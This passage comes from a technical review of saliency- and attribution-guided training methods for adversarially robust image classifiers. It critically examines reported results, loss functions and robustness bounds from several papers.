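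Unlike a penalty on the whole gradient, a selective penalty doesn't reduce the slopes of the useful features, so the margin is more likely to stay large. But a network that can no longer use one feature may rely more on the others, which would increase the unmarked part of the sum.

### Who or what supplies the mask

People can draw the masks, but marking every pixel of every image takes a lot of work. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a few coarse bounding boxes can reduce reliance on misleading features about as well as guidance in words. Chen, Chen and colleagues' explanation-guided training also needs a mask of the region that should matter.

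An attacker can still exploit features that an annotator judges relevant to the task. For example, the fine texture of a bird's feathers helps identify its species, but an attacker can alter that texture with changes too small to see.

A second network can replace the annotator. The program compares the attributions of the network being trained with those of this reference network, and treats features that only the network being trained uses as suspect. This needs no human labour, but the reference network may itself depend on fragile features. Using the trained network's own saliency map to judge features takes the fewest resources, but may classify whatever the network already relies on as acceptable.

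### Guidance that holds around the image

The masked penalty, like the plain one, measures the gradient only at the training images and can leave it large nearby. Ghitu and colleagues' method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest masked gradient in a whole region:

L + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so ξ changes only the marked features. If this maximum is δ, the slope never exceeds δ along the way, so changing the marked features by a distance of up to ε changes the output by at most δε. The limit ε can be fairly large, since changes to irrelevant features should not affect the network's output.

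Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches with PGD-like steps. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 carries a range of possible values through the forward and backward passes, which gives a guaranteed but loose upper bound.

The three procedures, as the paper prints them, do not match the loss. They measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original image. A large but constant gradient would not be penalised, so the program also has to penalise the gradient's size.

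The experiments test reliance on shortcuts, which are clues that predict the label in the training data but not in general. In Decoy MNIST, for example, a clue beside each digit reveals the label during training but is misleading at test time. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of test images where the classifier is least accurate. The table compares ordinary training and the 2017 penalty with the three versions of R4. It also includes the previous leading method, which combines the 2017 penalty with a limit on how much marked features can change the output.

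| Training | Decoy MNIST, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group | Plant, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.39% | 82.02% | 51.66% | 52.53% |
| 2017 penalty | 85.43% | 72.53% | 63.00% | 64.80% |
| Previous leading method | 88.05% | 83.33% | 70.91% | 75.97% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.92% | 87.28% | 78.15% | 66.45% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.51% | 85.65% | 66.65% | 79.20% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.70% | 85.39% | 71.52% | 82.25% |

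Even the simple penalty greatly raises worst-group accuracy, and at least one version of R4 improves on it in every column. Some of the differences are unreliable. On the plant images, the standard deviation between runs was about 21 points for the 2017 penalty and 29 for Rand-R4.

The 2017 penalty lowered average accuracy on ISIC by almost 10 points. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to relevant and irrelevant features alike. They attribute such losses partly to the strong weight decay that the older method needs, which smooths the network's response to every feature. On Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with marked regions, Adv-R4 matched the 99.10% accuracy of ordinary training, while the 2017 penalty lowered accuracy to 95.53%.

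R4 also needs fewer masks. Ghitu and colleagues report that it works with annotations on only 20% of the training images.

None of these scores measures accuracy under attack. A network that ignores a decoy in the corner of an image may be just as easy to fool with changes to the digit itself. R4 addresses an attacker who can change only the marked features, which is a much weaker threat model than one where the attacker can change every pixel within an L-infinity bound.

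### Letting the network's own saliency decide

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, do aim at attackers. They need no annotator, because the network's saliency map M selects the features to penalise. Their loss is

L + λₘ · Σᵢ sᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)² + λⱼ · ‖J‖_F²,   sᵢ = 1 if Mᵢ ≤ β, otherwise 0

The selective term uses a threshold β to penalise the loss gradient only at features with low saliency. The Jacobian term still penalises the derivatives of all the class scores at every feature, so the combined penalty is never purely selective. Each term has a weight of 0.5.

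To build the map, the program adds random noise to the image and computes the gradient at the noisy copy. A small trainable layer then turns this gradient into a map that should look like the image, following the method of Chan and colleagues. The map is meant to pick out the object so that the penalty applies to the background.

Penalising only low-saliency features makes some sense for an L-infinity attack, in which thousands of weak features can add up to a large effect. But a harmful feature that the network depends on heavily may well have high saliency, and the selective term then does not penalise it.

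On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report 57.6% accuracy for their method under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 46.1% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy is 90.1% for their method and 87.0% for adversarial training. Another table in the same paper lists what appears to be the same network, a ResNet-20 with 90.1% clean accuracy, at 53.7% under PGD and 57.6% under FGSM. The 57.6% reported for PGD may therefore be an FGSM result in the wrong column.

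Even 53.7% would be well above the 39.1% for the adversarially trained ResNet-20 in that table. But according to the table's caption, the new method was trained "with AT" (adversarial training), so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the gradient terms.

The attack is also open to doubt. Seven steps of PGD are a weak test, and Liu and colleagues report no AutoAttack result. They increased ε to check for misleading gradients and found that accuracy stopped falling at 0.5 and above, which they take as a good sign. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image grey, so if the defence still appears to work at that strength, the attack has probably failed.

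The paper's most direct comparison of the selective penalty with the plain one is a small study in which 11 people looked at MNIST digits that an attack had altered until the network gave the attacker's chosen answer. Participants found the attacker's digit the most plausible reading in 20.2% of cases with the selective penalty and 16.4% with the plain one. This favours the selective penalty, since mistakes that a person might also make are less alarming. But the difference is small, and it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds within a fixed limit.

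### Features that matter differently to different classes

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to plain penalties. A penalty on the gradient of the correct class's logit can't detect a patch of background that strongly raises a rival class's logit but has no effect on the correct class's. An attacker can still use that patch.

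Their alternative covers all the classes without a mask. They interpret the logits fᵢ as describing a probability density over images, in which the density of an image x, whatever its class, is proportional to Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)). They penalise the norm of the gradient of its logarithm:

∇ₓ log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ∇ₓfᵢ

where pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i. The right-hand side is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by how likely the network considers each class.

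The objection applies to a penalty on one logit, but less clearly to the loss-gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

∇ₓL = Σᵢ pᵢ∇ₓfᵢ − ∇ₓf_y

which already contains every class. A rival with a very low probability has little weight in this sum, but it has equally little weight in the new penalty.

A network can also make the new penalty zero at every input without changing its softmax probabilities, by subtracting log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) from each of its logits. A low penalty therefore can't guarantee robustness, and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

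Yang and colleagues tested it on BlockMNIST, where each image contains a digit and a meaningless "null block" in random order, one above the other. They define feature leakage as the size of the Integrated Gradients attributions inside the null block, which should be zero. The results for a simple fully connected network were:

| Training | Feature leakage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, L2 PGD | Accuracy, L-infinity PGD |
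|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 3.324 | 99.02% | 87.48% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

The density penalty reduces leakage more than the input-gradient penalty does and performs better under both attacks. It scores 1.3 points higher than PGD training under the L-infinity attack, but 7.3 points lower under the L2 attack and almost 6 points lower in clean accuracy. PGD training also reduced leakage nearly as much, without using information about which block was irrelevant.

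In larger networks, the density penalty reduced leakage, the reliance on the irrelevant block, more than the input-gradient penalty did, but it didn't make the networks noticeably harder to attack. In a ResNet-18, leakage was 3.057 with the density penalty and 3.969 with the input-gradient penalty, while accuracy under L2 attack was almost equal, at 89.93% and 89.69%. A VGG11, another convolutional network, showed the same pattern, with accuracy under attack differing by less than 0.1 percentage points between the two penalties.

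The density penalty outperformed the other penalties more clearly on natural images. A ResNet-18 trained with it on CIFAR-100 kept 41.10% accuracy under L-infinity PGD at ε = 1/255, compared with 30.95% for the input-gradient penalty and 29.06% for ordinary training. At ε = 3/255, its accuracy fell to 13.38%. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was less than 1 percentage point lower than under PGD, so PGD did not greatly overstate robustness. These comparisons on natural images don't include an adversarially trained network.

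A penalty without a mask can also reduce reliance on shortcuts, but not reliably. In CelebA-Hair, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, and classifiers use gender to guess hair colour. The input-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 49.90% to 82.66%, and the density penalty raised it to 85.62%. But on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue, the input-gradient penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 58.18%.

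### The LIME-guided loop

*Explainability-Guided Defense*, the January 2026 paper from a group at the University of South Dakota, combines most of these ideas. It begins with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and repeats a cycle of explanation and retraining. LIME, which estimates influence by hiding parts of the image, gives each feature j a score βⱼ. The program then flags a feature as spurious if it meets any of three conditions:

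- Irrelevance: |βⱼ| exceeds a threshold τ, although a well-trained ResNet-50 that serves as the reference doesn't treat the feature as important.
- Sensitivity: the derivative |∂f/∂xⱼ| exceeds a threshold. The text again compares the feature with its importance in the ResNet-50.
- Instability: βⱼ varies by more than a threshold across altered copies of the input.

The program sets the flagged features to zero in the training images. It also adds a penalty on the network's gradient at those features and trains on FGSM examples, so the full loss is

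L + α · L_adv + λ · (1/|S|) · Σ over j in S of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

where S is the set of flagged features and L_adv the loss on the FGSM images. After retraining, the program runs LIME again and updates S. It stops when the measured robustness settles or the attribution maps become consistent.

The formula that combines the three conditions leaves out the comparison with the ResNet-50, so, read literally, it flags every feature with a high LIME score, including the panda's face. Agreement with an undefended ResNet-50 also doesn't make a feature safe, since that model is itself easy to attack.

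An earlier version of the method, described in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024), raises two further problems. It collects the flagged features from the whole dataset into one set. The same pixel position can show grass in one photograph and an animal's eye in the next, so a single set of positions can't separate background from object. The paper also describes running LIME on the test inputs. If those inputs influence the retraining, the test no longer measures performance on unseen images.

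### Testing the CIFAR-10 evidence

Both papers report the same accuracies under attack for CIFAR-10. The clean accuracies below come from Nayyem and colleagues, who ran PGD for 40 steps.

| Attack | Undefended network | LIME-guided network |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 87% | about 85% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 2.81% | 39.15% |

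FGSM training alone could produce a gain like the 27 points reported under PGD at ε = 0.01. The undefended network had no adversarial training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the LIME scores from the effect of the attacked images. The obvious control is FGSM training without the masks and the penalty. The conclusion of *Explainability-Guided Defense* mentions ablation studies, which would remove one component at a time, but the paper presents no results from them and none for AutoAttack.

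Results from other papers suggest that adversarial training alone could explain the whole gain. The LIME-guided network has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, as one would expect from milder adversarial training. The network that Finlay and Oberman trained on attacks at 2/255 beat the LIME-guided network on both measures, even though they tested it against slightly stronger attacks (8/255, compared with 0.03). The architectures and attacks differ, so these figures can't prove that LIME added nothing.

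Clean accuracy also falls more than the 2026 paper's introduction suggests with the claim of improvements "without compromising clean accuracy". On CIFAR-100, Nayyem and colleagues report a drop from about 61% to 55%.

The results on corrupted images are harder to believe. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other damage. Under FGSM at ε = 0.01, the LIME-guided network averages 87.15% accuracy on these images but only 72.59% on clean ones. *Explainability-Guided Defense* does not explain this reversal, but the undefended network shows it too, with 70.30% on damaged images and 54.29% on clean ones, so the cause probably lies in the experiment and not in the defence.

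In the 2024 paper, the LIME-guided network's accuracy on corrupted images levels off at around 70% when not under attack. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.01, its accuracy is 90.72% on images with altered brightness and 89.32% on those with speckle noise. An attack that searches for errors should not raise accuracy by 20 points, so the two sets of figures probably come from different networks or different images.

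In *Explainability-Driven Defense*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), from the same group, trained a separate network on 90,000 images from CIFAR-10-C and tested it on 20,000 others. The full set has 950,000 images, made by damaging the same 10,000 photographs in 95 ways. Unless the researchers kept all versions of each photograph on one side of the split, the network was trained on slightly different versions of many test photographs. A similar split in the LIME experiments could explain the high scores, but neither LIME paper describes one.

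With fog, the LIME-guided network's accuracy under FGSM hardly changes as ε grows from 0.01 to 0.03 (57.69%, 57.08% and 57.48%), while its accuracy under PGD falls from 34.31% to 2.01%. This is the typical sign of catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training. It is less pronounced with the other kinds of damage, but it shows why an FGSM result can't replace a stronger test.

### A bound that ignores small gradients

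*Explainability-Guided Defense* also offers a theoretical guarantee. The standard first-order estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example is

min over j ≠ y of (f_y − fⱼ) / ‖∇ₓ(f_y − fⱼ)‖_q

where q is 1 for an L-infinity attack and 2 for an L2 attack. The paper's "attribution-aware" bound keeps the numerator and replaces the denominator with

‖∇ₓf_y ⊙ (1 − m)‖_q

where m is 1 at flagged features. The flagged features thus disappear from the norm. The proof, however, assumes only that their gradients are smaller than some threshold, and a small number isn't zero.

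For an L-infinity attack, the difference can be large. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 0.03 on some image, the unflagged features contribute 0.5 to the gradient's L1 norm, and 1,000 flagged features each have a gradient of 0.001, contributing another 1.0. The paper's formula gives a distance of 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 to the nearest adversarial example, but the true distance is 0.03/1.5 = 0.02. An attack at ε = 8/255, about 0.031, therefore succeeds on this image, even though it is smaller than the distance given by the formula.

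The mistake matters much less for an L2 attack. The same 1,000 gradients have an L2 norm of √1000 × 0.001, or about 0.032. If the gradients of the unflagged features have an L2 norm of 0.5, including the flagged ones raises it to 0.501. An L-infinity attacker gains far more from many tiny gradients, and the paper's experiments use L-infinity attacks.

Adding k · s to the denominator makes this part of the bound valid for an L-infinity attack on a linear classifier, where k is the number of flagged features and the margin's derivative with respect to each is at most s. The corrected formula gives 0.02 in the example. It also shows that making each flagged gradient small isn't enough when there are many of them.

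The new denominator also leaves out the gradient of the rival class's logit, fⱼ. An attacker can succeed by raising that logit without lowering the correct one. Subtracting the largest logit from every logit, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's construction, makes ∇ₓf_y zero on every correctly classified image. The paper's formula would then give an infinite distance to the nearest adversarial example, even though the network's decisions have not changed.

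The theorem's assumptions don't fit the method either. The program flags a feature because its score or gradient is above a threshold, but the theorem assumes that both are below their thresholds for every flagged feature. Retraining might lower them, but then the next round of the loop would not flag those features. The formula is also a first-order estimate that ignores curvature, so it could not guarantee a minimum distance for a deep network even with the right gradients.

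### Masking alone, with Grad-CAM

The Grad-CAM experiments of Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a mask, because they use neither adversarial examples nor a gradient penalty in training. They took a convolutional network with six convolutional layers and retrained it for 100 epochs on masked images. A ResNet-50 supplied the heat maps that decided what to hide. They compared three kinds of mask:

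- A binary mask keeps the regions where the heat map exceeds 0.8 times its mean and blacks out the rest.
- A blurred mask replaces the less important regions with a smoothed version of the image.
- A difference mask darkens regions that the network in training relies on more than the ResNet-50 does.

The difference mask is closest in concept to LIME. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, it raised accuracy under FGSM from 28.26% to 30.37% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 8.91% to 8.26%. From ε = 0.02 onwards, PGD accuracy was 0.00% with or without the mask. According to Wang and colleagues, the binary mask helped against PGD only at low ε.

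The largest reported improvement under PGD is for the blurred mask. At ε = 0.10, the network trained with it had 9.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 0.00% for the undefended one, but random guessing would score about 10%. The blurred-mask network stays between 9.31% and 10.46% at every ε from 0.01 to 0.10. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, it scores between 0.74% and 1.20%. These figures are no better than guessing, so they can't count as robustness.

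A simple model suggests why masking might do so little. In a linear model, an input that is always zero during training doesn't contribute to its weight's update, so the weight keeps its old value unless weight decay shrinks it. An attacker can still exploit that weight by changing the input at test time. This argument applies only partly to convolutional networks, because they share weights across positions and the masks vary from image to image. Masking does not reliably reduce the model's sensitivity to an input, which a gradient penalty targets directly.

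The undefended networks in the two studies also perform very differently under PGD at ε = 0.01, with 8.97% accuracy in the Grad-CAM study and 44.06% in the LIME study. The architectures differ, and the attacks may differ in strength too. Finlay and Oberman's attacks reduced an undefended network to 29.18% accuracy at a smaller limit of 2/255, or about 0.008. The LIME study may therefore have used a relatively weak attack, which would make both of its networks look more robust than they are.

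## Does keeping attributions stable under attack keep predictions stable?

Stable attributions guarantee stable predictions only for some attribution methods, and in most experiments they add little or no robustness beyond what adversarial training provides. The clearest guarantee is for Integrated Gradients of the loss, because these attributions sum to the change in the loss. Networks trained to keep these attributions small have more stable attribution maps than adversarially trained networks, but usually lower robust accuracy.

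### Attacks on the map

An attacker can change an attribution map and leave the label alone. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou demonstrated this with the Iterative Feature Importance Attack, which several later papers use as their test. It looks for

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D( A(x), A(x + δ) ),   with the same predicted class for x and x + δ

where A is the attribution map and D measures how much two maps differ. Chen, Wu and colleagues, who proposed robust attribution regularisation in 2019, show its effect on a photograph of a windflower. An ordinarily trained network gives the right label before and after the attack. But of the 1,000 most important pixels in its Integrated Gradients map, only 0.1% are still among the top 1,000 afterwards. With their training methods, about 60% are.

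This overlap is one of two common measures of stability. The other, Kendall's rank correlation, compares the order in which two maps rank all the pixels. It is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) discusses the opposite kind of attack, the "interpretability sneaking attack", which changes the label while keeping the map similar. Earlier researchers had found these attacks hardly more difficult than ordinary ones, at least when they compared the maps for a single class.

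A model's attributions can stay completely stable under attack while its predictions change. The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs from the earlier example has the same margin gradient at every point, so no attack can change its gradient map, but an attack can still change its decisions.

### From attributions to adversarial loss

Chen, Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by applying Integrated Gradients to the training loss instead of a class score. Their path runs from the original image x to a perturbed image x′, without a black baseline. The attribution of pixel i is then

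IGᵢ(x, x′) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂L(x + t(x′ − x))/∂xᵢ dt

and completeness gives

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = L(x′) − L(x)

Each attribution is therefore one pixel's share of the damage that the attack does. The training objective adds the largest attributions that an attacker can produce to the ordinary loss:

L(x) + λ · max over x′ of s( IG(x, x′) )

Here x′ ranges over the images within ε of x, and s is some measure of size. If s is the plain sum and λ = 1, the objective becomes

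L(x) + max over x′ of [ L(x′) − L(x) ] = max over x′ of L(x′)

which is the objective of adversarial training. So adversarial training already limits attributions to some extent. The limit is loose, because positive and negative attributions can cancel. If an attack gives one pixel an attribution of 5 and another −5, the map has changed a great deal but the sum is zero.

The L1 norm adds up absolute values, so nothing cancels. A sum can never exceed the sum of its terms' absolute values, which means that

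L(x) + max over x′ of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ ≥ max over x′ of L(x′)

Training that lowers the left-hand side lowers a ceiling on the adversarial loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues call this version IG-NORM. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, keeps the adversarial loss and adds the norm with a weight β:

max over x′ of { L(x′) + β · ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ }

A plain input-gradient penalty is a crude version of IG-NORM that ignores how the gradient changes along the path. If we approximate the integral using only the gradient g at x, the attributions become (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)gᵢ, and their largest possible L1 norm in the L-infinity ball is ε‖g‖₁.

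For a one-layer model with a suitable convex loss, the sum and the L1 norm of the attributions lead to exactly the same objective, but this isn't necessarily true for deep networks. In the one-layer case, the worst perturbation changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so all the attributions are positive and none cancel out in the sum.

The ceiling on the adversarial loss may also be too high to be useful. At the end of IG-NORM training on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically about 1 and the attribution norm was between 10 and 20. If these are values per image, the ceiling is between about 11 and 21, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. Chen, Wu and colleagues blame the optimisation, which became very unstable in deeper networks.

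### Why the guarantee needs the right kind of map

The derivation depends on completeness, which many saliency maps lack. The entries of a raw gradient don't add up to the class score, and neither do those of Grad-CAM, because it discards negative regions. Rescaling a map to a fixed maximum, as is common for display, also removes information about the size of the score. A penalty on changes in such maps can be small even when the prediction changes completely.

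Singh, Kumari and colleagues, in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, give a related inequality for maps that do satisfy completeness:

|f_y(x) − f_y(x′)| ≤ ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖₁

where f_y is the score of the correct class. If the map barely changes, neither does that score. The converse doesn't hold, since large changes in a map can cancel and leave the score where it was.

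Even this inequality doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose the logits are 3 for "panda" and 1 for "gibbon". An attacker who raises the gibbon logit to 4 changes the prediction to "gibbon" without changing the panda logit or the panda map. The training method of Singh and colleagues is further from providing a guarantee, because it encourages the raw gradient of the class score to resemble the image.

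### Results of training for stable attributions

*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* adds two terms to IG-SUM-NORM. The first concentrates the correct class's attributions on a few pixels and spreads those of the strongest competing class evenly over the image. The second penalises attribution changes more heavily at pixels that were already important. The paper reports the following results alongside those of Chen, Wu and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD, then the average or median overlap between the most important pixels before and after an attack on the attribution map.

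| Dataset | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | With the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.47% / 62.56% | 81.43% / 71.36% | 88.17% / 72.45% | 89.53% / 81.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.01% / 46.12% | 65.95% / 59.22% | 70.26% / 72.08% | 71.61% / 81.50% |
| Traffic signs | 83.24% / 68.85% | 75.24% / 74.81% | 77.12% / 74.04% | 82.33% / 77.15% |
| Flowers | 41.91% / 55.87% | 24.26% / 64.68% | 47.06% / 66.33% | 51.47% / 69.50% |

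All three attribution methods keep the maps more stable than adversarial training does, but their robust accuracy is lower on the first three datasets. IG-NORM, which drops the adversarial loss, is between 7 and 18 points behind adversarial training. It still does far better than ordinary training, whose robust accuracy is at most 0.01% on every dataset except traffic signs, where it is 21.05%.

The flower dataset is the exception, but its test set has only 136 images. IG-SUM-NORM leads adversarial training by 7 images there, and the two extra terms add another 6. IG-NORM used λ = 0.1 on this dataset, and a weight below 1 no longer guarantees an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which may partly explain why it did so badly.

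Changing the architecture had a much larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained a WideResNet on the flowers with ordinary seven-step PGD, and it reached 69.85% accuracy under attack, 28 points more than the smaller network in the table. Adding the two extra terms raised this to 74.26%, again a difference of 6 images if the test set was the same. On traffic signs, a WideResNet trained with the extra terms scored 2.3 points lower than one trained with adversarial training.

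The method of Singh and colleagues also produced steadier maps and weaker defences. They tested it with 40-step PGD at ε = 8/255:

| Dataset | Adversarial, map overlap | Adversarial, robust accuracy | Attribution method, map overlap | Attribution method, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.00% | 44.07% | 92.90% | 37.58% |
| SVHN | 39.67% | 50.12% | 61.37% | 43.56% |
| Traffic signs | 86.13% | 87.49% | 91.96% | 84.66% |
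| Flowers | 80.84% | 69.85% | 79.84% | 33.08% |

The attribution method had higher clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on SVHN. Some of the lost robustness may therefore reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. But on the flowers dataset, clean accuracy was only 0.6 points higher, while robust accuracy was almost 37 points lower.

The extra computation is considerable. Chen, Wu and colleagues evaluate the integral at 50 points for each parameter update and at 5 or 10 points inside each step of the attack. They also need second derivatives, as a gradient penalty does. Singh and colleagues obtain usable second derivatives by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, when they compute their attribution term. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead seek stable attributions through implicit regularisation, which avoids the computation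 that explicit curvature penalties require.

### Can an interpretability term replace adversarial training?

Boopathy and colleagues argue that earlier methods compared the wrong maps. Their remedy for the panda and gibbon problem is to compare the maps of both classes. Let A(x, c) be a map for class c whose entries sum to the logit f_c(x). If an attack changes the label from y to a rival r, completeness gives two inequalities:

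‖A(x, y) − A(x′, y)‖₁ ≥ f_y(x) − f_y(x′)

‖A(x, r) − A(x′, r)‖₁ ≥ f_r(x′) − f_r(x)

Adding the right-hand sides gives the original margin, f_y(x) − f_r(x), plus the rival's lead on the attacked image, f_r(x′) − f_y(x′). That lead can't be negative if the attack has succeeded. The average of the two map distances must therefore be at least half the original margin:

½ · [ ‖A(x, y) − A(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖A(x, r) − A(x′, r)‖₁ ] ≥ ½ · [ f_y(x) − f_r(x) ]

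With logits of 3 and 1, no attack can change the label to "gibbon" unless the average distance is at least 1. A network whose maps never moved that far within the ball would be safe on this image. As with a gradient penalty, shrinking all the logits doesn't make the network more robust, because it reduces the gap between the logits along with the distance.

They apply the idea to class activation maps (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. CAM adds up a network's last feature maps using the weights of its final layer, without a ReLU, so the map's entries sum to the logit. Because a defender doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, the training term includes the map change of every wrong class, weighted by that class's softmax probability on the perturbed image.

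The method has two forms. Int searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, and Int2 uses the one that raises the classification loss most. Both add the resulting map distance, weighted by 0.01, to the ordinary loss on clean images.

Int2 generates the same kind of adversarial examples as PGD training, and its map distance limits how much the logits can change on them. This weakens Boopathy and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability alone can defend against attacks. Int2 is similar to TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the predicted probabilities for an image and its attacked version. CAM adds a finer, region-by-region comparison.

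They tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with 200-step PGD. All the defences used ε = 8/255 in training.

| Training | Clean | Robust, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% |
| TRADES | 76.5% | 46.0% | 17.0% |
| Int with the correct class's map only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% |
| Int | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% |
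| Int2 and adversarial | 68.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% |

The comparison between one class and two supports their theory, since adding the rival classes to Int raises robust accuracy by 20.5 points at 8/255. The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing, because 17.0% is very low for a WideResNet trained at this ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 45.8% for theirs, though with a shorter attack, and even the best network in this table is 12 points below that. The interpretability term may therefore not improve a stronger baseline.

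The results also come from only 200 test images, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points. PGD probably stalled on a few images, because the undefended network kept 6.0% accuracy at every ε from 6/255 to 10/255, where a strong attack should reduce it to about zero.

On MNIST, adversarial training was still more accurate at the training ε of 0.3, with 89.0% against 79.0% for Int and 84.5% for Int2. At ε = 0.4, its accuracy fell to zero, while Int2 kept 38.5% and Int2 combined with adversarial training kept 62.0%. So the map term helped mainly against perturbations larger than those used in training. Boopathy and colleagues checked that accuracy fell as ε grew and as PGD took more steps. This rules out some symptoms of gradient masking but doesn't replace a gradient-free attack.

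A similar mismatch affects the results on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. Int had 46.0% accuracy under attacks with ε = 4/255, compared with 23.0% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Training used ε = 0.003, which is less than 1/255. An adversarially trained network with a larger ε would also have lost clean accuracy and gained robustness, so it would have been a fairer comparison.

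The interpretability term does less well against other kinds of attack. With a small CIFAR-10 network, Int scored lower than adversarial training on four of five attacks that neither method was trained on, including artificial snow and changes to the compressed image file. Most of the differences were only a few points.

Their paper also contradicts the earlier results for IG-NORM. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Boopathy and colleagues measured 0.5% robust accuracy, while Chen, Wu and colleagues reported 81.43%. The networks differed, and the settings may have too, but the gap is so large that neither figure is a reliable guide to the method in general.

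### Changing map stability on purpose

The most direct experiment adds a stability term to adversarial training and checks whether robust accuracy moves. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, used

L(x_adv) + λ · ‖A(x + ζ) − A(x)‖₂²

where ζ is random noise and A multiplies each pixel by its gradient. A positive λ makes the map steadier under noise, and a negative λ makes it less steady.

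They measured stability with an attack that tries to give one image the map of another. Their score is the final squared distance between the attacked map and the target map, and they interpret a larger distance as a more robust explanation. These are the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255 for the accuracies and units of 10⁻⁷ for the distances.

| Training | Distance before the attack | Distance after it | Robust accuracy |
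|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 16.9 | 6.9 | 35.11% |
| With λ > 0 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 35.25% |
| With λ < 0 | 19.0 | 7.6 | 34.86% |

Robust accuracy varied by less than half a point, while the final distance varied almost sixfold. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

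However, this measure is questionable because if training makes all the maps smaller, the distance between any two of them shrinks even without an attack. Dividing the attack's progress by the starting distance gives 59%, 64% and 60% for the three rows. The attack was about equally successful each time in relative terms, so the extra term seems to have changed the scale of the maps much more than their stability.

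Another limitation is that the noise comes from a standard Gaussian distribution. If the formula is taken literally, the noise has a typical size of 1, over thirty times ε. Stability under large random noise is a different goal from stability under the worst small perturbation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this term adds nothing to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but weaker evidence about stability terms in general.

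Some of their other results show a change. With the plain gradient as the map and λ > 0, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 29.09% to 37.69%, while the small network's fell from 35.11% to 29.68%. The Fashion-MNIST results also vary, but several can't be right. One network has 69.88% clean accuracy and 86.81% accuracy under attack, but accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

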